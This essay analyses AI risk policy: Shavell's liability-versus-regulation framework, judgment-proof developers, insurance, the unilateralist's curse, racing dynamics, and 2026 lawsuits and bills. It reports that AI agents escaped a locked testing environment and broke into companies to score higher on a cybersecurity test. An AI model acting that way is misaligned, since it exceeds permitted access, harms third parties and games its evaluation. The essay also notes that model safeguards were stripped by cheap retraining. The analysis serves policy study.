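A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to prevent any harm that costs less to prevent than to compensate. No official has to tell it how, and companies that harm nobody never have to deal with the state.

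### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that bear on the choice between liability and regulation.

| Consideration | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company knows more than the state about the risk and how to reduce it | The state knows more than the company |
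| Ability to pay | The company could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed everything the company owns |
| Escaping suit | Victims can find out who harmed them, and will sue | Victims cannot identify or prove the cause, or each loses too little to sue |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts hear few cases | Checking in advance costs less than many lawsuits |

Shavell concludes that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents, while the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

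Developers generally know more about their AI models than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability. They have trained and tested the models, and a regulator would depend on them for much of its information. But developers don't know everything about their models. Arbel, Tokson and Lin point out in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that models acquire abilities nobody programmed, and that researchers keep finding new uses for models already on the market. A government may also know things that no developer does, such as which groups are trying to obtain a pathogen.

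The administrative cost of licensing depends on who has to apply. Reviewing a million users at $200 each would cost $200 million, nearly all of it spent on harmless people. Reviewing ten developers at $5 million each would cost $50 million. Under liability, a court would spend nothing until someone suffered harm. Liability does well on these two considerations, so the argument for a licence depends mainly on cases where companies cannot pay damages or victims cannot sue.

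### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a company worth $20 billion plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $500 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth twice as much to society as it costs.

But the company cannot lose more than it has. If the disaster happens, it pays $20 billion and goes bankrupt, so its expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. It would come out $300 million ahead by skipping the precaution. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court's judgment cannot make it pay the full damages.

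The company would have to be worth $50 billion before the precaution paid for itself. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth far more than that, so liability might be enough to make it take the precaution in this example. But a rich company can sometimes put its most dangerous work into a small subsidiary with few assets. The harm could also be much larger. If a disaster killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $100 billion to society but only $10 billion to a company worth $1 trillion. The company would still buy the $500 million precaution, but not one that cost $20 billion, even though society would gain $80 billion from it.

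The calculation includes only money. Managers might take the precaution because they don't want to kill anyone, or because bankruptcy would end their careers. If so, the public's safety depends on their conscience or ambition, and the state would be relying on every developer to have managers like them.

### Harm that victims cannot trace

Even a company that can pay damages may expect to avoid liability. Suppose a developer could afford the full $100 billion but has only a 30% chance of losing in court. Its expected payment is $300 million, so again it has no financial reason to spend $500 million on the precaution. A court could correct this by multiplying the damages by ten-thirds whenever a victim won, but the developer might not be able to pay the resulting $333 billion.

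Some AI harms are easy to trace. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had escaped from a locked testing environment and attacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Liability suits a case like this fairly well because Hugging Face knows whom it could sue and OpenAI can probably afford the damages.

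A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with the developer. Even if the police catch him, the developer can argue that he freely chose to commit the crime and that he might have managed it without the model. Nuclear law limits the first defence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm other people cause if it failed to take adequate security measures, and they think AI companies should carry similar responsibility for misuse.

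The second point is harder to answer. In the earlier example, a model raised each attacker's chance of success from 0.7% to 1%, so if an attack succeeds, there is only a 30% chance that the model made the difference. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) discusses two kinds of rule for such cases. Under a threshold rule, the defendant pays in full if the chance that it caused the harm exceeds a set level, usually 50%, and otherwise pays nothing. The developer in this example would never pay, however many attacks succeeded. Under a proportional rule, it would pay 30% of the damage from each successful attack, which on average equals the harm the model adds.

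Proportional liability can also help when victims cannot tell which company's product hurt them. Many companies made the drug DES to the same formula, and women whose mothers had taken it decades earlier could not show whose pills had harmed them. In 1980 California's highest court let these women recover damages from each maker according to its share of the market. A court could treat the developers of several similar models the same way, but it would need to know how much each model helped attackers. With DES, doctors could at least study many patients, whereas a pandemic that someone started with a model's help might be the only one of its kind.

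### Harm that nobody can undo

Liability also protects people by giving companies a reason to correct their mistakes. If an online model leads to $1 billion of harm in its first year, its developer can respond to lawsuits by fixing or withdrawing the model before the second year. A developer that has published the weights can fix only its own copy. If the harm continues at the same rate for ten years, the developer owes $10 billion, but it can do little to reduce that amount after publishing the weights.

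Copying and altering a model can be quick and inexpensive. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment with a Meta model that had cost about $5 million to train. The model refused to explain how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus until researchers spent roughly $200 on further training that removed its safeguards. A leading open-weight model of that period was a file of about 140 gigabytes, which an ordinary home connection could download in a little over an hour. If a court had ordered the developer to take the file down the morning after its release, other people could already have had copies.

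Liability can still influence an irreversible decision, because a developer that expected to pay the whole $10 billion would think harder before publishing. But irreversibility gives the state only one chance to get the developer's incentives right, and a company that cannot pay or might escape suit has the wrong incentives when it decides whether to publish.

### Insurance

The state could make every developer insure itself against the harm its models might cause. An insurer liable for the full $100 billion would charge about $1 billion to cover a 1% risk, and almost nothing if the company took the precaution, so taking it would save the company a net $500 million. Because the company already stands to lose $20 billion of its own, requiring any cover above $30 billion would be enough to make the precaution worth buying.

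Imposing liability afterwards works only if insurers can pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Nuclear power has the same problem. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps a nuclear operator's liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims would be paid quickly after an accident, but the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do.

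Insurers also need losses that happen at different times. An insurer of the hundred firms in the earlier example could plan for about one claim a day, but might go bankrupt if a shared model caused a hundred claims at once. Insurers would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. If they guessed that the risk was 0.2% when it was really 1%, the premium for $100 billion of cover would be $200 million, and the company would again do better to skip the precaution.

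To the researcher, mandatory insurance might feel much like a licence. If the law forbids her to work without cover, an insurer that turns her down stops her just as an official would. She may have no right to know why, though she could at least try another insurer.

### Duties, standards, taxes and disclosure

A duty of care requires a company to act reasonably and makes it liable for harm if it doesn't. American courts do not accept that a practice is reasonable merely because everyone follows it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached this duty because the tug had no working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could save. On the same reasoning, a court would probably find that a developer should have spent $500 million to avoid $1 billion of expected harm. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary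 AI standards already have some legal force for this reason. But victims still need evidence of what the developer did, which is hard to get when companies keep their safety practices secret. And even if a company worth $20 billion is found liable, it cannot pay $100 billion in damages.

A safety standard avoids the problem that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the law requires the precaution and fines any company that omits it $600 million, whether or not the model does harm. A company worth $20 billion can pay that fine, so it will spend the $500 million on the precaution instead. If inspectors catch only half the companies that cheat, a fine of a little over $1 billion has the same effect. The risk of judgment-proof companies therefore justifies some kind of rule in advance, but not specifically a licence. A licence adds a check before release. That check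 may matter little for an online service, because an inspector who finds a breach can order the company to withdraw the model. It matters more for published weights, because an inspector may not find the breach until others have copied them, when the company can no longer withdraw them.

A tax can also change a company's choice before any harm occurs. The state could charge $1 billion for releasing the model unless the company takes the precaution. But officials would need to know the size of the risk to set the right tax. If they thought it was 0.3%, they would set the tax at $300 million, and the company would pay it rather than take the precaution.

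Charges work better than licensing for some accumulative harms. If the 300 researchers who overloaded the volunteers had to pay $100 for each weekly report, some would hold back their less important reports, and the fees would raise up to $30,000 a week to hire more people to check the rest. Nobody would have to decide which researchers deserved permission. But a fee would not protect anyone from a terrorist, because the terrorist would pay it.

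Disclosure gives courts, investors and customers better information, and it helps a regulator that knows less than the developer. Disclosure protects people best when they can act on what they learn, as a shareholder can by selling her shares after reading Anthropic's warning about catastrophic incidents. Reading the same warning doesn't enable a hospital patient to avoid a pandemic.

These instruments can be combined. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argues that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape paying. A state could therefore license a model and still hold its developer liable. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body certify developers' safety practices and that companies taking part have their liability capped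 in return. The cap would have to be high, or the certification very demanding, because in the worked example a $20 billion cap would leave even Alphabet with an expected loss of only $200 million.

### Asking a court to stop development

A court can also order a company to stop before it does harm. On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

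The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- putting advanced models into use although they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
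- putting models into use that their developers could lose control of

The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means harming the public's health or comfort. These are allegations, and Bot Mutiny found no ruling on them by 13 November. The fourth practice fits most easily into existing law, because breaking into computers is already a crime. It is harder to name a law that forbids a company to develop superintelligence.

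Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings, such as a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Such warnings are relevant evidence, but a court that relied heavily on them would give executives a reason to stop issuing them.

Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the court to find that the company created a public nuisance and breached its duty of care to consumers (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In September the state also requested an order barring OpenAI from building new models without outside supervision, and that request is still pending, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In October eight more states sued OpenAI, seeking an order against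 self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

Like a licence, a court order takes effect before the harm and doesn't depend on whether the company could pay. But it binds only the companies in the case, so their competitors could carry on. OpenAI made a similar point when it said that policies should apply to the entire industry. If the Florida judge granted the state's request, OpenAI would need an outsider's approval for each new model, which would in effect be a licence for one company. The court would also have to choose the overseer, decide what tests were good enough and settle disputes about each model, all without technical staff. Courts are better suited to stopping a particular dangerous release than to supervising an industry for years.

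### The most optimistic developer decides

So far the worked examples have involved one company with the wrong incentives. Caution can also fail when several developers all want to do the right thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member takes the step only if she believes it will benefit the public. If the step is in fact harmful, one member who overestimates its value is enough to harm the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a member.

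If *N* developers each have a chance *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten developers who are each wrong 5% of the time, that is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

Every developer in the example is right 95% of the time, and none is greedy or careless. Their estimates don't have to be optimistic on average either. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' calculations, estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, and the project's net harm equals one standard deviation of the estimation errors. With only four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%.

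The chance of a dangerous release is lower if the developers' errors are correlated. If the ten developers formed five pairs whose members always reached the same conclusion, it would fall to about 23%. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, they would all be wrong together and the chance would be 5%. Real developers' errors are probably partly correlated, because they use some of the same tests and read the same research but have different models and staff.

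Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. The unilateralist's curse is milder when someone can undo the action, which is possible with an online service but not with released rabbits or published model weights.

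The members of a group can avoid the unilateralist's curse without a licence if they share their evidence, if each becomes more cautious because others could also act, or if they agree to follow a vote. If release required the votes of at least six of the ten developers, and their errors were independent, the chance of wrongly releasing the dangerous model would fall to about one in 360,000. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They kept to the agreement until scientists settled on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

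A licensing authority achieves something similar by making one decision for everyone. If it were no more accurate than a single developer, it would approve the dangerous model 5% of the time. A developer would still have to want to release the model, so if the authority's errors were independent of the developers', the overall chance of release would be 5% of 40%, or 2%. If the authority relied on the developers' own tests, it would repeat many of their mistakes and add less protection. Mandatory insurance offers less protection of this kind when there are many insurers, because a developer needs to find only one that underestimates the risk.

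### A race that no developer will leave alone

AI developers also compete for money and prestige, which makes a voluntary agreement harder to reach than it was for the microbiologists. Suppose two companies can each race to build more powerful models or slow down to make them safer. The numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to one of them.

| | The other company slows down | The other company races |
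|---|---|---|
| This company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| This company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company gains a point by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the situation of the leading AI companies. A penalty of 2 points for racing would change the bottom row to 2 and −1. Each company would then do better by slowing down, and both would get 3 instead of 1.

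The companies' position may be less difficult than that. If racing ahead of a cautious rival were dangerous, it might be worth only 2 points instead of 4. Each company would then gladly slow down if it were sure the other would too, and they would need a reliable way to check on each other more than they needed punishment.

There is good evidence that many people in the industry would like everyone to slow down if necessary. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text. The letter describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that work, but does not ask anyone to slow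 down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both their companies endorsed it. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

The letter is weaker evidence of what most employees think. By one count that thezvi quotes, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. It is easy for a company to favour a slowdown that may never happen, and an established company might welcome rules that hold back new competitors. A company will also sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI paused its training after the break-in at Hugging Face, and said after Florida's request in September that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. These were responses to particular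 failures, and a short pause is easier for a company to accept than an open-ended one.

Companies that try to solve the problem by private agreement may break competition law. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four paying subscribers had sued the companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed to restrain competition and so reduced the value of subscriptions. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. Amodei, who outlined such legislation in November,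 had acknowledged the antitrust problem in his essay.

A law that binds every developer would avoid that problem and remove the advantage of being the least cautious. The law could set a safety standard instead of requiring a licence, since large enough fines would also change the numbers in the table. A licence is better when one company's breach would be irreversible, because its rivals would otherwise have to trust it not to cheat even once.

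### When the authority is wrong

When one authority decides for everyone, its mistakes affect everyone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block a project that would do good. If ten agencies each had to approve a safe model, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing it, the model would be blocked about 40% of the time. A single licensing authority would block safe models less often than ten would, but still more often than developers deciding separately, because at least one developer will almost always release a safe model.

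Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 models are dangerous, and that the authority and each of ten developers misjudge 5% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. If the developers decided separately, they would release about 40 of the dangerous models and practically all the safe ones. If the authority decided for them, it would approve 5 of the dangerous models and block 495 of the safe ones. It would therefore block about 14 useful models for each of the 35 dangerous releases it prevented. That would probably be worthwhile if the dangerous models could help someone start a pandemic. If they could only help criminals break into a few more networks, the public might well be safer with the dangerous model and the 14 useful ones, some of which would find and repair flaws.

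A regulator can also give people false confidence. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, officials and companies in Japan's nuclear industry followed formal safety procedures while overlooking serious dangers. A licensed AI company might similarly stop looking for problems once it had passed the official tests, and its customers might stop asking about them.

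Some people think unilateral action has done more good than harm. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues consider this objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the Pentagon Papers to the press. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the rebels who were right better than those who were wrong, and that a vote could include outsiders as well as the people able to act. They also admit that deferring to existing institutions can mean deferring to biased ones.

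National licences may also recreate the problem among countries. If ten countries each have a 5% chance of approving the dangerous model, the chance that at least one approves it is again about 40%, and open weights published in one country soon reach the others.

### Making society harder to hurt

A government could instead focus on reducing the damage a dangerous model does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. If they are right, there may be time to prepare.

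For cyberattacks, resilience means backups, faster repairs and hospitals that can work without their computers. For pandemics, it means early detection, cleaner indoor air and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. These measures work against an attacker who uses a foreign model, an illegal copy or no AI at all, and they require nothing from researchers. They also protect people when a licensing authority has approved a model that it should have refused.

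Resilience can even make liability work again. In the worked example, suppose better preparation cut the possible damage from $100 billion to $15 billion. The company, worth $20 billion, could then pay in full. The expected harm would fall to $150 million, so the company would be right to skip the $500 million precaution.

Resilience helps less against a disaster that could happen before the preparations are ready. Replacing old software in every hospital might take a decade, while developers release new models every few months. No amount of preparation compensates the people who die in the first weeks of a pandemic, and preparation is useless after extinction. A government could gain time with a temporary licensing requirement, but it would have to use that time to prepare, because delaying a release does not by itself make people less exposed.

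### Where permission in advance has the clearest advantage

Requiring permission in advance has the clearest advantage over liability for population misuse risk, where a release is irreversible and one success among many users would be a catastrophe. An example is publishing the weights of a model that substantially helps users design a pandemic pathogen. No company could pay for the harm, the victims might never learn which model the attacker had used, and the most optimistic developer would decide for everyone whether to release such a model. Few organisations can train one, so licensing releases would also be cheap to administer.

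Accumulative harm usually builds up slowly enough for the state to measure it and respond. Fees, quotas and general limits can reduce the total, such as the number of reports that overwhelm volunteers, without an official judging each person. Requiring permission may still help if the harm becomes irreversible beyond some point, but its purpose is then to limit how many people act. A lottery for permits might do that just as well as examining each applicant.

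Liability also handles systemic harm poorly, because a firm that adopts a popular model pays for its own failures but not for the extra damage caused when a hundred firms fail together. Licensing each firm separately would not help either, since each might pass every test. A regulator could instead require essential services to keep a backup that doesn't depend on the shared model, and limit how many of those services rely on one supplier.

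The security researcher's work is very different from the pathogen model. If she carelessly lets an exploit escape, the damage will often be small enough for her insurer to cover, and the owners of the affected software can repair it. Liability and something like Mill's register would together give the public much of the protection that a personal licence would.

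## What the licence should cover, and whether it would work

The sixth premise of the licensing argument is that the licence fits the risk and would work. Even where requiring permission in advance has a clear advantage over liability, it can fail if the state licenses the wrong activity or attackers find a way round the licence. Whether the premise holds depends on which activity needs permission, which models or people the law covers, and what attackers can get without a licence.

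### Five things a state could license

A state could require a licence to run an AI company, train a model, offer it as an online service, publish its weights, or use it.

| Activity that needs a licence | Risk it mainly reduces | Who bears the burden | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a frontier AI company | Theft, careless testing, and systemic harm from faults that many customers share | A few large companies | Move abroad, or stay below the size limit |
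| Training a model | Escape or theft before release | Anyone with a large computing cluster | Train abroad, or use methods that need less computing |
| Offering a model online | Population misuse | The developer, and customers who have to wait | Call the release a test, or call a new model a minor update |
| Publishing the weights | Population misuse that nobody can reverse | Open-weight developers and the people who rely on them | Publish from another country, or leak the file |
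| Using a model | Population misuse, and accumulative harm if the licence sets a quota | Every applicant, nearly all of them harmless | Borrow or steal an approved account, or use another model |

A company can be dangerous in ways that no test of a single model would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, mention how a company handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. Licensing the company is also better suited to systemic harm than the other options. The authority could require a supplier to report how many hospitals depend on its model and to warn those hospitals before each update. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so a company licence would probably need a separate check on releases.

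A check on releases can come too late, as it would have for the agents that broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. A licence for training or internal use could have set conditions on the test environment. But an authority licensing training has no model to examine, so it has to judge the developer's security and its forecast of what the model will be able to do.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, tests of the original model are a poor guide to the versions people make from it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes how users retrain a published model, merge it with others, connect it to tools and upload the result for others to alter again. Nobody has to test these versions. Toh and Jain therefore want evaluators to check whether a model's safeguards survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. If removing the safeguards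 costs a few hundred dollars, the authority should judge the model as though it had none.

A developer that wants to keep its weights private may fail. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them publicly. A licensing scheme for publishing weights therefore also needs security rules for developers that don't plan to publish them.

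### Licensing the user

Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work resembles a system of user licences, but some of its conditions would stop a criminal better than others. A criminal can describe honest work as easily as a security researcher can, so an applicant's description does little unless Anthropic compares it with what the user goes on to do. Anthropic can make that comparison using the data it keeps. The security requirement matters because anyone who steals an approved account also gets its access.

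Toh and Jain propose a public version of this system, in which independent evaluation bodies would assign AI systems to three tiers. Anyone could use the lowest tier anonymously, for learning. Users of the middle tier, for research and development, would register and accept monitoring, with stricter monitoring for more capable systems. The top tier would be open only to vetted organisations with a legitimate need, and nobody could download its models. Evaluators would consider a system's capability, how independently it acts, where people use it, and its purpose and safety record, then assign the highest tier that any of these indicated.

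The researcher works alone, so she might not count as a vetted organisation, however careful she was. Toh and Jain require access for auditors and for people who test systems by attacking them, so she might qualify as one of these. A law that adopted their tiers would have to include independent researchers explicitly, or it would exclude her for lacking an employer.

User licences can also limit the total amount of an activity. If each of the 300 researchers in the earlier example could submit one report every six weeks, the volunteers would receive 50 a week, which is as many as they can check. But every researcher would get the same quota, however useful their reports were. Charging a fee, or letting the volunteers ignore weak reports, might lose fewer useful reports.

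### Which models need a licence

A licensing law needs a trigger, a test that determines which models or companies the law covers. Most proposals base the trigger on the amount of computing used to train a model, the model's measured capabilities, or the size of the company.

The amount of computing used in training is attractive as a threshold mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations, and a later version added a condition about cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this threshold would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, because its training used too little computing. The model was a much smaller version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, and it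 beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such models do better on many tasks when they have longer to think, which uses computing after training has finished.

A threshold low enough to cover o1-mini would also have covered many less capable models. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would cover a company that trained an equivalent model today, even though newer models have far surpassed GPT-4.

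Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a particular ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations this year would take about 2.2 × 10^25 in two years, well below SB 1047's threshold. Cheaper chips would also let more companies afford training runs above it. The law would then fail to cover some dangerous models while covering more and more ordinary ones.

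Counting the operations is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing another model used to produce training data, or the computing lost when a training run crashed. The answers affect which models the law covers, and a company near the limit has a reason to prefer answers that keep its model below it.

Licensing by measured capability is closer to what the state cares about, but the wording has to be precise. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked. Unless regulators defined deception narrowly, for example as misleading a model's own developer during a safety test, the ban could cover most models on the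 market.

Small changes in a definition can also matter a great deal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. Someone could plausibly argue that existing models already meet that definition. The bill they later introduced refers to a system that beats people in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

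Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the trigger on the company, for example on its yearly spending on AI research or computing. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as businesses because their products change quickly. This approach would have covered o1-mini because OpenAI spent heavily, whatever the size of its latest model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier regulation should for now mainly help officials and the public understand the risks, and they do not say whether companies should need a licence.

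The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that members of both parties introduced in July 2026, uses both computing and company size to decide which developers it covers. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's supporters said that tying coverage to research spending would spare start-ups from unnecessary rules. The example below applies the three kinds of trigger to four invented models.

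| Model | More than 10^26 operations | Dangerous in tests | Developer meets the highest revenue and spending limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A giant company's large model that writes only routine text | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The same company's small model that writes working exploits | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A university's small model that designs toxins | Not covered | Covered, if somebody tests it | Not covered |
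| A large, dangerous model from a start-up that has spent $12 billion and sold nothing | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The start-up would avoid the continuous outside assessment that the largest companies need, because the bill requires it only of companies that meet a revenue condition as well as a spending one. The start-up would still have to publish a report on its model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a model can be dangerous before its developer has sold anything. Congress could extend the assessment to such start-ups by removing the revenue condition.

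The bill also lets officials raise the computing, revenue and spending limits, but not lower them. This prevents officials from gradually extending the law to small companies. It also means that if dangerous abilities become cheaper to produce, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

A sensible law could use spending or computing to decide which developers officials should examine, and measured capability to decide which releases they may refuse. The company with the routine model would then only have to undergo tests. The university's model needs a different rule because it is small and specialised, like the drug-discovery system that proposed nerve agents, and a trigger aimed at large companies would miss it. A narrow rule for models that specialise in pathogens or toxins would address more of the danger without covering every university laboratory that trains a model.

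### What the current proposals would forbid

Several American proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a dangerous model, but they differ on whether a developer must wait for permission.

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. It faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. They had not yet published a text, so *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described its terms from a Reuters report. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Unlike these proposals, the European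 Union's AI Act is already in force.

| Text | What a developer may not do without permission | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Build or sell advanced AI, or release it to the public; nobody may build superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The developer's plans and the department's reviews |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing, unless an emergency order applies | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
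| Senate draft | Probably nothing, but the government could block certain releases | Federal officials, with a right to go to court | Unsettled; the negotiators disagreed about who should run safety tests |
| Amodei's outline | Use a much stronger model to help build the next one before a waiting period ends; the government could also block risky training | The federal government | Risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the companies |
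| EU AI Act | Nothing, as far as general-purpose models are concerned | The European Commission, after a model reaches the market or the developer breaks a duty | The developer's own evaluations, incident reports and the Commission's investigations |

The Sanders and Casar bill would create a licence. Stan reports that companies would need a charter from the new department to build or sell systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the bill's sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

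Before any of that, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI until the department had all its staff and had set clear rules. If Congress created the department but then refused to fund it, the pause could last for years without anyone voting to extend it. With a fixed end date, Congress would have to decide again whether to continue the pause. That matters for consent, because a legislature that votes for a pause while the rules are written has not necessarily accepted a permanent ban.

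The FRONTIER Act would require licences for auditors but not for models. The largest developers would have to hire an approved outside organisation to continuously assess their safety practices. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding.

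The bill's definition of catastrophic risk fits population misuse and loss of control much better than other harms. To meet it, a model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon, by acting without human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or by evading control. If criminals used a model in 1,000 separate break-ins that each cost $5 million, the total damage would be $5 billion, but no single incident would qualify. An ordinary fault that stopped a hundred firms at once would probably not qualify either.

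The definition is better than many company policies in one respect. A developer may disregard information that people could already find elsewhere, unless the source is another foundation model, the kind of general model the bill regulates. This would stop twenty developers from each excusing a small increase in danger by pointing to the model released the week before.

Auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard adds up benefits and harms across everyone, which contractualists object to. The model in the earlier example, which cured a million people and led to 1,000 deaths, would probably pass.

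Under the Senate draft, as Stan describes it, developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A power to block differs from a licence when officials are slow. If an agency can examine only ten models in the time that companies finish twenty, a licence makes the other ten wait, while a power to block lets them go on sale unexamined. That may be acceptable for an online service, because the agency can still order the company to withdraw a dangerous model. It is not good enough for published weights. Even an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so a stranger who had already downloaded the file could continue using it.

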